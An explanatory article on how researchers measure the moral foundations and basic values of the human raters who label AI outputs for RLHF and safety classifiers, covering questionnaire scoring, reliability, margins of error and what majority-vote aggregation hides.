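# Measuring the moral and value orientations of human raters who label AI outputs

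## Why the values of raters are measured

Companies that build chatbots and content filters pay people to judge text and images. These people are called raters (many papers write "annotators" or "labellers"), the things they judge are rated items, and their judgments, such as a 4 on a five-point scale of offensiveness, are ratings. Raters disagree a great deal, especially about what is offensive, harmful or rude. Some researchers therefore give them questionnaires to find out whether differences in moral concerns or broad life values explain the disagreement. The questionnaires come from psychology, where researchers use them to study politics, religion and cultural difference. Whether they also help explain how people judge machine-written text has to be tested.

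### How ratings enter AI systems

The best-known use of ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, raters rank several responses from a language model. If more than one person ranked the same responses, the developers then combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They use the result to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response. Finally, they train the language model further to produce more responses that score well.

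The reward is a number that nobody observes. Developers infer it from the comparisons, often with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present in a form equivalent to this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The formula has no term for the rater, so it cannot distinguish indecision within raters from disagreement between them. For example, if A wins two comparisons out of three, the fitted difference is about 0.69 whether every rater wavers between the responses or two thirds of the raters always choose A and the rest always choose B.

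These comparisons may come from very few people. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its InstructGPT paper, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and usually showed each comparison to only one of them. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that most projects used fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model. In one project, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. Newer figures are scarce because the developers of major models virtually stopped describing their raters after 2022, according to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025).

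Ratings also train safety classifiers, which flag or block offensive text. Raters label a large set of comments, and the classifier learns to reproduce their labels. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a study of raters in 21 countries, treats this and RLHF as two ways of emulating human assessments of language. A third use is evaluation, in which raters judge a model's outputs and their answers need not be used for training. One such dataset, DICES-990, holds about 51,300 safety ratings of 990 chatbot conversations. Its 119 raters lived in the United States and India (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*).

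Developers now use other signals alongside human ratings. In mathematics and coding, they can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have a language model apply it, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks whose answers can't be checked. Rubrics still reflect human values because people choose the criteria, and those people may be a much smaller group than the raters the rubric replaces.

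### What a majority vote hides

Suppose three raters judge four chatbot responses on a scale from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (extremely offensive), and a 4 or 5 counts as a vote for "offensive".

| Rated item | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Joke about a prayer | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | Not offensive |
| 2. Joke about a pilgrimage | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | Not offensive |
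| 3. Curt reply to a question | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | Not offensive |
| 4. Ridicule of a user's stutter | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.7 | Offensive |

The first three items have the same average. One is a curt reply that nobody minds much, and the other two are jokes that Ana finds highly offensive and the others find barely offensive. Both jokes pass the majority vote. A classifier trained on the last column would treat jokes about religious practice as acceptable, and its developers would see no sign that anyone had objected. Chloe's votes match the majority on all four items, Ben's on three and Ana's on two. Ben's ratings are also low throughout (he averages 1.5, Ana 3.75), which could mean that he is harder to offend or that he reads the scale differently.

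Publishing the share of votes would help only a little, because Items 1 and 2 would both show 33% and a user of the dataset could not tell whether one person had dissented twice or two people once each. The individual ratings show that Ana dissented both times, but only information about Ana can suggest why. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) sorts datasets by how much of this information they include. The least detailed contain one aggregated label per item. More detailed ones add the distribution of labels, then each rater's anonymous labels, and the most detailed include facts about the raters, such as their answers to surveys about their values.

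Prabhakaran and colleagues also measured the loss on eight labelling tasks from three real datasets. For each rater, they computed Cohen's kappa between that person's labels and the majority's. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When raters had to spot disgust, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 raters. When they had to judge whether a text was positive, agreement was very low for more than 450 of 1,481. The paper allows that some of these people may have worked carelessly.

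Differences between social groups were far smaller. On the second of those tasks, White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37. The gap is statistically significant but only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and neither gender nor political affiliation made a significant difference. These figures show that a majority vote overrides a large minority of raters, but that race, gender and politics are weak predictors of which ones. They do not support a claim as strong as that of *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, which describes the majority vote as "a primary site of demographic discrimination".

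Keeping the individual ratings also has practical benefits. A rater may label two similar sentences consistently while the majority label changes, and a model trained on majority labels then has to learn from inconsistent data. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) instead describes a model that predicts each rater's labels separately while sharing most of its layers among them. It matched or beat the baseline models on seven subjective tasks. Developers who keep the individual ratings can still calculate the majority later, but they can't recover Ana's answers if they keep only the majority labels in the last column of the table.

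### From error to backgrounds to values

For decades, researchers in language processing treated disagreement among raters as error. Xu and colleagues trace that habit to tasks such as tagging parts of speech, where experts assumed there was one correct answer and recorded it as the "gold" label. Large-scale crowdsourcing then brought in many more raters, and tasks such as hate speech detection gave them more to disagree about. Raters continued to disagree when the work shifted to chatbots. Xu and colleagues report that raters in two public preference datasets disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and that plain error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. One of the datasets, HelpSteer2, first included only the mean of several raters' scores, and its creators later added the individual scores.

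Once researchers treated disagreement among raters as information, they began to record raters' age, gender, ethnicity and country to learn who was disagreeing. These records are still patchy. Saakyan and colleagues screened 1,062 candidate papers on safety data and found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information about their raters. Researchers turned to values later. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 22 papers from 2014 to 2019, and none aimed to align a model with human values; they were about preferences in translation and dialogue. Psychologists had tools for measuring values long before that. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, credits the first psychological theory of values to Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport, who published it in 1931 and built one of the first values questionnaires on it. Saakyan and colleagues note that raters' moral values have predicted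 safety labels better than broad demographic groups have, but that collecting data on those values is costly.

### Three uses for a values score

The simplest use of raters' scores on a values questionnaire is to compare the raters with a reference population that answered the same questionnaire. A company could find, for example, that its raters care much less about tradition than its users do. Because this comparison doesn't use any ratings of AI outputs, it can't show whether the difference affected them.

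To explain why raters disagree, researchers have to compare raters' questionnaire scores with their ratings. Several people must rate the same items, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether a rater is harsh or was given items that deserve harsh ratings. The analysis has to report how much of the disagreement the scores account for, as well as whether the link is significant. A high score on a questionnaire about religious purity would fit Ana's ratings of the two jokes, but it wouldn't prove that her views on purity explain them, because she may differ from Ben and Chloe in many other ways.

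Finding out whose judgments a model follows requires comparing its outputs with people's ratings of the same items, as Davani and colleagues did for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. Knowing the make-up of the rater pool is not enough, because other people's judgments also shape the finished model. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they were also aligning the model to their own preferences, because they wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about edge cases.

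How much a mismatch in values between raters and the public matters depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. First, raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case a rater with unusual values is a poor substitute. InstructGPT's raters fit this description, since Coyne reports that OpenAI marked down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Second, raters may supply evidence, either about facts, where expertise counts, or about what a community thinks, where the pool should usually resemble the community. Third, they may have some authority to decide how a system behaves, like a small legislature, but on Coyne's account they have it only if they are a random or representative sample. The mismatch is therefore a serious defect in a pool that speaks for the public, but no defect in one meant to copy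 its employer.

### Values, concerns, attitudes, preferences and categories

Suppose Ana is 58 and lives in Portugal. Her age group and country are demographic categories, and people within them hold many different views. Ana also believes it is wrong to degrade what others hold sacred, even when nobody gets hurt. This is a moral concern, a kind of consideration she treats as relevant to right and wrong. Moral foundations theory classes it as purity.

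A basic value is a broad goal that need not be moral. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance" that guide people's lives. If Ana, for example, cares more about keeping up the customs of her family and her church than about novelty and excitement, tradition ranks high among her values. This ranking is part of the concept, since two people can both care about tradition but differ in what they would give up for it.

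An attitude has a definite object, and *Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025) describes it as the extent to which a person views that object positively or negatively. Ana, for example, opposes Sunday opening for shops, which is an attitude. She also likes chatbots to answer briefly and without jokes, which is a preference about AI responses. *Towards a Sociology of Attitudes* separates social attitudes, which are meant to hold generally, from personal tastes. Ana's opposition to Sunday opening is a social attitude because she thinks that shops in general ought to close, while her liking for short answers is a taste she does not think everyone ought to share. Papers on AI often blur these terms. Kirk and colleagues found that some define "preferences" as stylistic taste and others as principles of behaviour.

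These are related, but none can replace another. Schwartz gives an example from the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who prioritized tradition and conformity tended to agree less, while those who prioritized universalism (tolerance and concern for everyone's welfare) or pleasure tended to agree more. These are tendencies in a large sample, so many traditional people could still have agreed. Linking a value to one person's rating of one chatbot response is harder still. Ana's 5 for the prayer joke could come from her concern for purity, her attachment to tradition, her attitude to the Church, or a dislike of jokes by chatbots.

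### Traits, reliability and validity

A rater can state her age, but psychologists have to infer her concern for purity from her answers to several statements. They treat this concern as a trait, which is a lasting characteristic. Each answer also depends on chance factors such as odd wording, a bad mood or a misread word. These factors differ from statement to statement and partly cancel out in an average, while the trait affects all the answers in the same direction. Training a reward model relies on similar reasoning, with raters' comparisons of AI outputs in place of answers to statements.

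Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. If purity scores in a group have a variance of 0.80, and 0.20 of that is error, reliability is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Researchers estimate it by checking how closely the answers to different statements agree, or by questioning the same people again later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave essentially random answers on several issues.

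A score is valid if it measures what researchers take it to measure, and it can be reliable without being valid. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of two raters, one who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may answer very consistently while rating different things. The same problem can arise with questionnaires, since respondents may understand a word such as "pure" or "loyal" differently.

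Ratings need the same scrutiny as questionnaire scores. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets, including PRISM, which contains people's ratings of their own chatbot conversations. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If a person would rate the same response differently next week, their values score can't reliably predict the rating. A weak link between scores and ratings can therefore mean either that the value has little to do with the judgment or that one of the two was measured badly.

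## Moral foundations questionnaires and their scoring

Researchers would normally score Ana on purity with a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004, after searching anthropology and evolutionary psychology for moral concerns that recur across cultures. They settled on five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On their account, people everywhere have the potential to develop all five, and each culture builds its own morality on them. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023; WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) cites a study of Brahmins in India, who thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Most people in Western countries would see nothing wrong with either.

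According to moral foundations theory, moral judgments are mostly quick and automatic, and they do not all stem from a single concern. Its developers have never insisted on a fixed number of foundations. *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) argued that the foundations need their own questionnaire because moral concerns are not just a subset of what existing values questionnaires measure.

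Moral foundations theory also sorts the foundations into two categories. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. In the four studies of *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally.

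Some researchers now average the foundations into one individualizing and one binding score, which is risky outside the United States. Atari and colleagues looked for clusters among the foundations in 19 other countries and found only one cluster in 16 of them. Care and equality formed a separate cluster only in Ireland and New Zealand. Peru also had two clusters, but equality was grouped with purity. A company with raters in Kenya and Mexico, both among the 16, would do better to score each foundation separately.

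### The questionnaire of 2011

The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-1) has 30 scored items, six for each of the five original foundations. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant 15 considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One of the care considerations is "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally". In the second half, they rate their agreement with 15 moral statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A foundation's score is the average of its six ratings, three from each half.

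The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* also contains two check questions that don't count towards any score. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant it is to morality whether someone was good at maths, and in the second half, they rate how much they agree that it is better to do good than to do bad. A respondent who rates maths ability as extremely relevant, or strongly disagrees that good is better than bad, is probably not reading the questions, and researchers can exclude them.

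The weak point of the MFQ-1 is its internal consistency, meaning how closely the answers to a foundation's six statements go together. Researchers usually report this as Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of reliability. If all answers are on a common scale, then

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. Psychologists commonly want an alpha of at least .70. The original figures, which *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action* lists, were .69 for care, .65 for fairness, .71 for loyalty, .74 for authority and .84 for purity. With six statements, an alpha of .65 means that the answers correlate at only about .24 on average, and that roughly a third of the variation in fairness scores is error.

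Later users have had similar trouble. *Moral Foundations' Methodological Foundations*, a review of 539 works that used the questionnaire, found that the average alpha was below .70 for four of the five foundations and that 38% of the studies gave no estimate of reliability. Researchers still use the MFQ-1, and *Moral Foundations and Obesity* (2025) reports alphas from .65 to .72. A short form with 20 statements does worse. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* (2023), De Buck and Pauwels gave a Dutch translation of it to 1,496 students in Ghent and obtained alphas between .41 and .53. Shortening a questionnaire usually lowers its alpha, but cutting care from six statements to four would reduce its original alpha of .69 only to about .60 if the average correlation between answers stayed the same. The students' alpha for care was .47. De Buck and Pauwels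 advise against using the short form.

Graham and colleagues deliberately accepted some inconsistency between statements. Six near-copies of one statement about chastity would produce a high alpha but miss most of what the theory means by purity, so they chose varied statements. That trade is reasonable, but it makes the score noisy. The two answer formats, relevance and agreement, added a problem that the need for breadth doesn't justify. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that the questionnaire fitted its intended structure much better once the model allowed for the difference between the two formats. MFQ-1 scores therefore partly reflect how people respond to a format.

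### The questionnaire of 2023

Atari and colleagues, who include Haidt and Graham, wrote a new set of statements for the MFQ-2. They began with 116 and cut them to 50 in three rounds of testing, with respondents from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They gave those 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other countries and kept 36, six for each of six foundations. They also dropped the relevance format, and respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well).

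| Foundation | Concern | One of its six statements |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding physical and emotional harm to others | "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." |
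| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group against others | "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon." |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and tradition | "We all need to learn from our elders." |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." |

Equality and proportionality replace fairness, because people who agree that a bonus should be fair may disagree about whether that means equal shares or the most for the hardest worker. The two scores had an average correlation of .21 across the 19 countries, ranging from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. If they were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation would be strongly negative.

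The MFQ-1 fairness score mixed equality and proportionality. In a separate, mostly American sample of 1,410 people who answered both questionnaires, it correlated at .33 with equality and .20 with proportionality. In the 19 countries, people further to the political right scored lower on equality and higher on proportionality. In a study of raters, a weak link between MFQ-1 fairness and some rating could therefore hide stronger, opposite links with equality and proportionality that cancel out.

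### From six answers to a score with a margin of error

Suppose Ana answers the six purity statements as follows (their wording is shortened here).

| Purity statement | Ana's answer |
|---|---|
| Chastity is a virtue | 4 |
| The body is a temple with something sacred inside | 5 |
| Keeping one's virginity until marriage is admirable | 3 |
| Natural medicines are preferable to synthetic ones | 2 |
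| An acquaintance's odd but harmless fetish would make me uneasy | 3 |
| Casual foul language upsets me | 5 |

A rater whose answers to the six purity statements add up to 22 has a purity score of 22 divided by 6, or 3.67. The scorer doesn't have to reverse any answers, because a higher number means more concern on all 36 statements. This makes scoring simpler, but someone who just likes to pick high numbers will score high on every foundation.

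How far to trust the 3.67 depends on the reliability of the score. For the MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues report omega, which makes use of each statement's loading. A loading is the strength of the link between a statement and the trait behind it, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. In the simplest case, with one trait behind all the statements,

omega = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of (1 − loading²)]

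The squared sum is the variation that the trait produces in the total score, and the last term is error. Six statements with loadings of .7 give an omega of 17.64 / (17.64 + 3.06), or .85. Unlike omega, alpha requires every statement to have an equally strong link with the trait, and it comes out too low when the links differ.

Reliability leads to a margin of error through the standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between a person's score and the score they would get without error:

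standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

For purity, the average standard deviation within the 19 countries is 0.81 and the average omega is .82, which gives a standard error of 0.34. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 0.67. The table shows the same calculation for each foundation.

| Foundation | Average omega | Lowest omega in any country | Average standard deviation | 95% margin for one person |
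|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .90 | .85 (Nigeria) | 0.74 | ±0.46 |
| Equality | .89 | .85 (Kenya) | 0.93 | ±0.61 |
| Proportionality | .83 | .77 (Argentina) | 0.67 | ±0.55 |
| Loyalty | .89 | .83 (Argentina) | 0.82 | ±0.53 |
| Authority | .86 | .80 (Belgium) | 0.74 | ±0.54 |
| Purity | .82 | .73 (Japan) | 0.81 | ±0.67 |

Ana's purity score therefore represents a true score between about 3.0 and 4.3, which is a wide range on a scale of 1 to 5. Comparing her with another rater is even less precise because both scores contain error. The margin for a difference between two people is 0.67 × √2, or about 0.95, so if Ben scores 2.83, the gap of 0.84 could be noise. Groups are easier to compare because measurement error adds a margin of only 0.07 to the average of 100 raters, although chance differences in who is in the group add more. All these margins are somewhat too narrow, since omega comes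 from a single sitting and leaves out any change in Ana's answers from week to week.

### Weak statements, and one that resembles the rating task

Averaging the six answers for each foundation gives every statement the same weight, although some statements measure their foundation much better than others. When Atari and colleagues fitted all six foundations to the answers together, seven of the 36 statements loaded below .30, the conventional minimum, on their own foundation. The weakest, about loyalty among members of a sports team, loaded at .10 on loyalty and .36 on authority. A proportionality statement about recognizing people's merits also loaded more strongly on authority (.40) than on its own foundation (.27).

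Three of the seven are purity statements, about the body as a temple (.21), natural medicines (.25) and foul language (.29). The statements about chastity and virginity load at .84 and .79, so the questionnaire measures concern with sexual restraint better than the rest of purity. Ana gave both of her 5s to weak statements. She averages 4.0 on the three weak ones and 3.3 on the others, so her score may overstate her concern with what the strong statements measure. The omega of .82 doesn't rule this out, because omega reflects whatever the six statements have in common, which may include loyalty or respect for authority.

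The statement "It upsets me when people use foul language like it is nothing" deserves special attention in research on raters. In the 19 countries, its link with loyalty (.28) was almost as strong as its link with purity. Atari and colleagues had found a loading of .63 on purity in an earlier round with 971 people from India, the United States and Iran. That analysis covered 73 statements, including several more about purity, so the statement's meaning seems to depend on who answers and on what else is in the questionnaire.

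Suppose Ana has to rate how offensive a chatbot response full of swearing is. She has already answered nearly the same question in the questionnaire. If her two answers agree, we learn that she is consistent about swearing, but little about whether a broader concern for purity shaped her rating.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Let answers to the foul-language statement correlate at .40 with raters' average offensiveness ratings, and answers to the other five purity statements at .10 each. Let the six statements correlate with each other at .43, which is roughly what a reliability of .82 implies. The correlation between the purity score and the ratings is then

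(.40 + 5 × .10) / √(6 + 30 × .43) = .90 / 4.35 = .21

Without the foul-language statement, the correlation between the purity score and the ratings is .50 / 3.69, or .14, and the share of variance that purity explains drops from 4.3% to 1.8%. If the other five statements were uncorrelated with the ratings, the full score would still correlate with the ratings at .09, which would be statistically significant in a sample of 1,000 raters.

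The overlap is a problem for anyone who wants to explain ratings, though it is harmless and may even help if the goal is only to predict them. One remedy is to recalculate the purity score from the other five statements and report both results. This lowers the score's reliability only from .82 to about .79. A supporter of the theory could object that disgust at swearing is a real part of purity and that dropping it makes the measure too narrow. Splitting the rated items by whether they contain swearing avoids that objection. If people with high purity scores also give higher ratings to offensive responses without swearing, such as a polite joke about a pilgrimage, the foul-language statement can't be the whole explanation.

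Other statements can overlap with other rating tasks. Answering the fetish statement is close to judging sexual content, and answering a care statement about people in emotional pain is close to judging whether an AI output would hurt someone. Researchers need to compare the questionnaire with their own rating instructions, because a statement that works well in a study of factual quality may nearly duplicate the rating task in a study of harm.

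### Objections and rival questionnaires

Some psychologists reject the idea of several foundations. Kurt Gray and colleagues trace all moral judgment to harm, and Nicolas Baumard and colleagues trace it to a sense of mutual fairness. Atari and colleagues reply that these theories offer no reason beyond simplicity for expecting a single foundation, and that the links between moral concerns differ from country to country. Their data show that people's answers vary along several lines, but not that the answers come from separate mental systems. A rater may value chastity because she believes that casual sex hurts people, so her purity score would reflect a concern about harm. If Gray is right, a purity score could still predict ratings, but it would be wrong to conclude that a separate purity instinct had produced them. The chapter *Moral Foundations Theory* partly sidesteps the dispute by stressing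 the theory's "pragmatic validity", or scientific usefulness.

Purity attracts the most criticism. In *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?*, participants typically judged purity violations that posed no health risk to be only slightly immoral or not immoral at all. They found violations of autonomy, meaning wrongs against other individuals, more disgusting and more tainting to the soul. If so, disgust is not specific to purity violations. Critics also complained that the MFQ-1 purity score partly measured religion, since one of its considerations was whether someone had acted in a way God would approve of. Atari and colleagues removed that wording and report that purity formed a single construct across sex, language and medicine, but the three weak loadings make this hard to accept fully. The new purity score also still has a correlation of .72 with a religiosity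 scale.

The MFQ-2 is more useful than its predecessor, the MFQ-1. In the sample of 1,410 people, it explained an average of 37% of the variance in 30 other psychological scores, compared with 30% for the MFQ-1. Its lead remained significant when the researchers left out proportionality. But the same people filled in the questionnaires that produced the 30 scores, so consistent answering habits and similar wording may inflate both figures. For example, purity had a suspicious correlation of .43 with a scale of psychopathic traits, as would be expected if some people agree with almost anything.

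The best-known rival theory, morality as cooperation, comes from Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues. They argue that morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation, and they divide it into seven parts: family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. They leave out purity because they see no direct connection between it and cooperation, and they treat care as part of family and group ties. Atari and colleagues object to leaving out purity because it is an especially strong concern outside the West.

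A preregistered study published in 2024 compared the two questionnaires in Türkiye, using a sample of 1,099 people that resembled the population in age and gender. Responses fitted the intended structure of each questionnaire well. Across eight outcomes, including religiosity, political views and performance on reasoning puzzles, the MFQ-2 explained an average of 12% of the variance and the cooperation questionnaire 5%.

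The order reversed for behaviour, which correlated more strongly with the cooperation questionnaire than with the MFQ-2. In one game, players could keep their money or put it into a pool that the researchers doubled and shared out equally. Contributions correlated at .22 with the cooperation questionnaire's total score and at only .06 with the MFQ-2 total, so the two scores explained about 5% and 0.4% of the variance. In a second game, players decided how much to give to another person. Giving correlated at .15 with the cooperation total, and care was the only MFQ-2 foundation with a significant correlation (.07).

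This is a weakness of the MFQ-2, though the comparison was not quite even. Respondents used a scale from 0 to 100 for the cooperation questionnaire but a five-point scale for the MFQ-2. The researchers also paid out the game choices of only two randomly drawn players and their partners. Sharing money is unlike judging text, so the result doesn't show which questionnaire would better predict offensiveness ratings. In the same test, respondents fell into two clusters, one with high scores on all six foundations and one with low scores on all six. This finding may matter more for research on raters. The researchers took it as evidence of a single overall moral dimension, but because agreeing with any statement raises the score, it could also reflect a habit of choosing high or low numbers.

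Other critics object to asking about general principles at all. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* points out that the agreement half of the MFQ-1, which was meant to capture judgments in context, also consists of general statements. The Moral Foundations Vignettes of 2015 instead use short scenes in which someone violates one of the foundations. On the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, respondents state how much money they would want to do something such as kick a dog in the head, with "never for any amount of money" as the top answer. Among De Buck and Pauwels's students, this scale fitted the five foundations better than the short MFQ-1 did. Its alphas were still modest (.53 to .71), and when De Buck and Pauwels merged the foundations into three groups, the groups correlated at .71 or more, so the scale barely separates one concern from another.

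Both of these measures predate the split between equality and proportionality. People judge concrete acts in vignettes, as raters do in their work, so vignettes may well predict ratings better than the MFQ-2 does. But this similarity also makes the overlap problem worse. If Chloe condemns a scene in which someone mocks a stutter and then gives a 5 to a chatbot response that does the same, she has made the same judgment twice. A link between her views on chastity and her ratings of jokes about prayer would probably be weaker, but it would reveal more about the reasons for her ratings.

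## Schwartz value surveys and their scoring

The MFQ-2 covers what people consider right and wrong, which leaves out much of what they care about. Ana may also want to be rich, to stay safe or to make up her own mind, and none of these goals is a moral foundation. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz published a theory of such goals, which he calls values, in 1992. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) derives them from three things everyone has to manage: their biological needs, their dealings with other people, and the survival and welfare of their groups. He therefore expects people in all cultures to recognize the same basic values, though they rank them differently.

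### The circle, and the move from ten values to 19

Schwartz places the values around a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones far apart. Power and achievement are neighbours because a person who fights for a promotion can gain both control over others and public success. Values conflict when pursuing one makes it harder to pursue the other, as when someone tries to dominate people and protect their welfare at the same time. The table follows the order of the circle, so its last row is also next to its first. GESIS, a German social science institute, calculated the correlations from the answers of 54,673 people in 29 countries to the 2012 European Social Survey.

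| Value | Goal | Narrower values since 2012 | Correlation with religiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought, action | −.11 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | – | −.14 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | – | −.14 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | – | −.10 |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance, resources | −.08 |
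| Security | Safety and stability | Personal, societal | .08 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Interpersonal, rules | .13 |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | – | .27 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring, dependability | .06 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern, nature, tolerance | .04 |

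Schwartz groups the ten values into four higher-order values. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) opposes self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Conservation here means keeping things as they are, while protecting nature is part of universalism.

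If a value correlates with an outside variable, its neighbours on the circle should correlate with that variable less strongly, and the values on the far side should have the lowest or most negative correlations. Religiosity fits this pattern well. Its correlation is highest for tradition and falls in both directions around the circle, to its lowest for hedonism and stimulation. Researchers can use the pattern to check results about raters. Suppose harsh ratings correlated at .20 with tradition but at zero with conformity, security and benevolence. Schwartz would take this break as a sign that several motives were at work, but chance or the wording of one statement would be at least as plausible an explanation.

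The circle is continuous, and Schwartz has always treated the boundaries between values as arbitrary. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) redrew them in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* because some of the ten values combined goals that predict different things. They cite research in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued a stable society tended to think that immigration had bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety was unrelated to this view. The old security score combined these two concerns. The refined theory splits six of the ten values and adds two on the borders: face (avoiding humiliation), between power and security, and humility, between conservation and self-transcendence. Answers from 6,059 people in ten countries supported the distinction between the 19 values and most of their predicted order. Some positions remain uncertain, and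 universalism and benevolence had swapped places in about half of an earlier set of 89 samples.

The split in conformity could matter for research on raters because the original conformity score combines two motives that may lead to different ratings. Someone who hates to upset people may rate a rude chatbot response harshly, while someone who always obeys rules may apply the rating guidelines to the letter, even where they are lenient.

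### Choosing a version for a pool of raters

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), lists 57 abstract terms such as "wealth", each with a short explanation. Respondents pick the most and least important terms and then rate every term from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the later Portrait Values Questionnaires (PVQs), respondents read descriptions of people, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and rate how similar each person is to them, usually from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). This format also works for people who have never put their own values into words.

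Schwartz compares his four questionnaires on several criteria, including whether they keep the ten values separate. To test this, researchers map the statements so that those with similar answers lie close together, then check whether each value's statements occupy a separate region.

| Version | Statements | Minutes for 90% of people | Average alpha of the ten values | Samples that separated all ten values |
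|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | 10–20 | .61 | 30% |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | 4–8 | .64 | 44% |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | 2–5 | .57 | 79% |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 4–8 | .77 | 80% |

The PVQ-RR takes no longer to complete than the PVQ-40 because each of its descriptions is one sentence instead of two. It is the only one of the four that scores the 19 narrower values. Those scores have an average alpha of .72, and all 19 values were distinct in 65% of samples.

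The 79% for the PVQ-21 makes it look better at separating values than it is. All its samples had more than 1,000 people and came from relatively developed countries, whereas most samples for the other versions had 150 to 300 people, and values are easier to separate in large samples. Factor analysis, which estimates the traits behind the answers, separates the values less well. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014), researchers who applied it to PVQ-21 data from several countries could distinguish only seven values. In GESIS's model of the German answers, achievement and power correlated at .98 and conformity and tradition at .92. A researcher who found that power predicted ratings in such data could not tell whether achievement was responsible.

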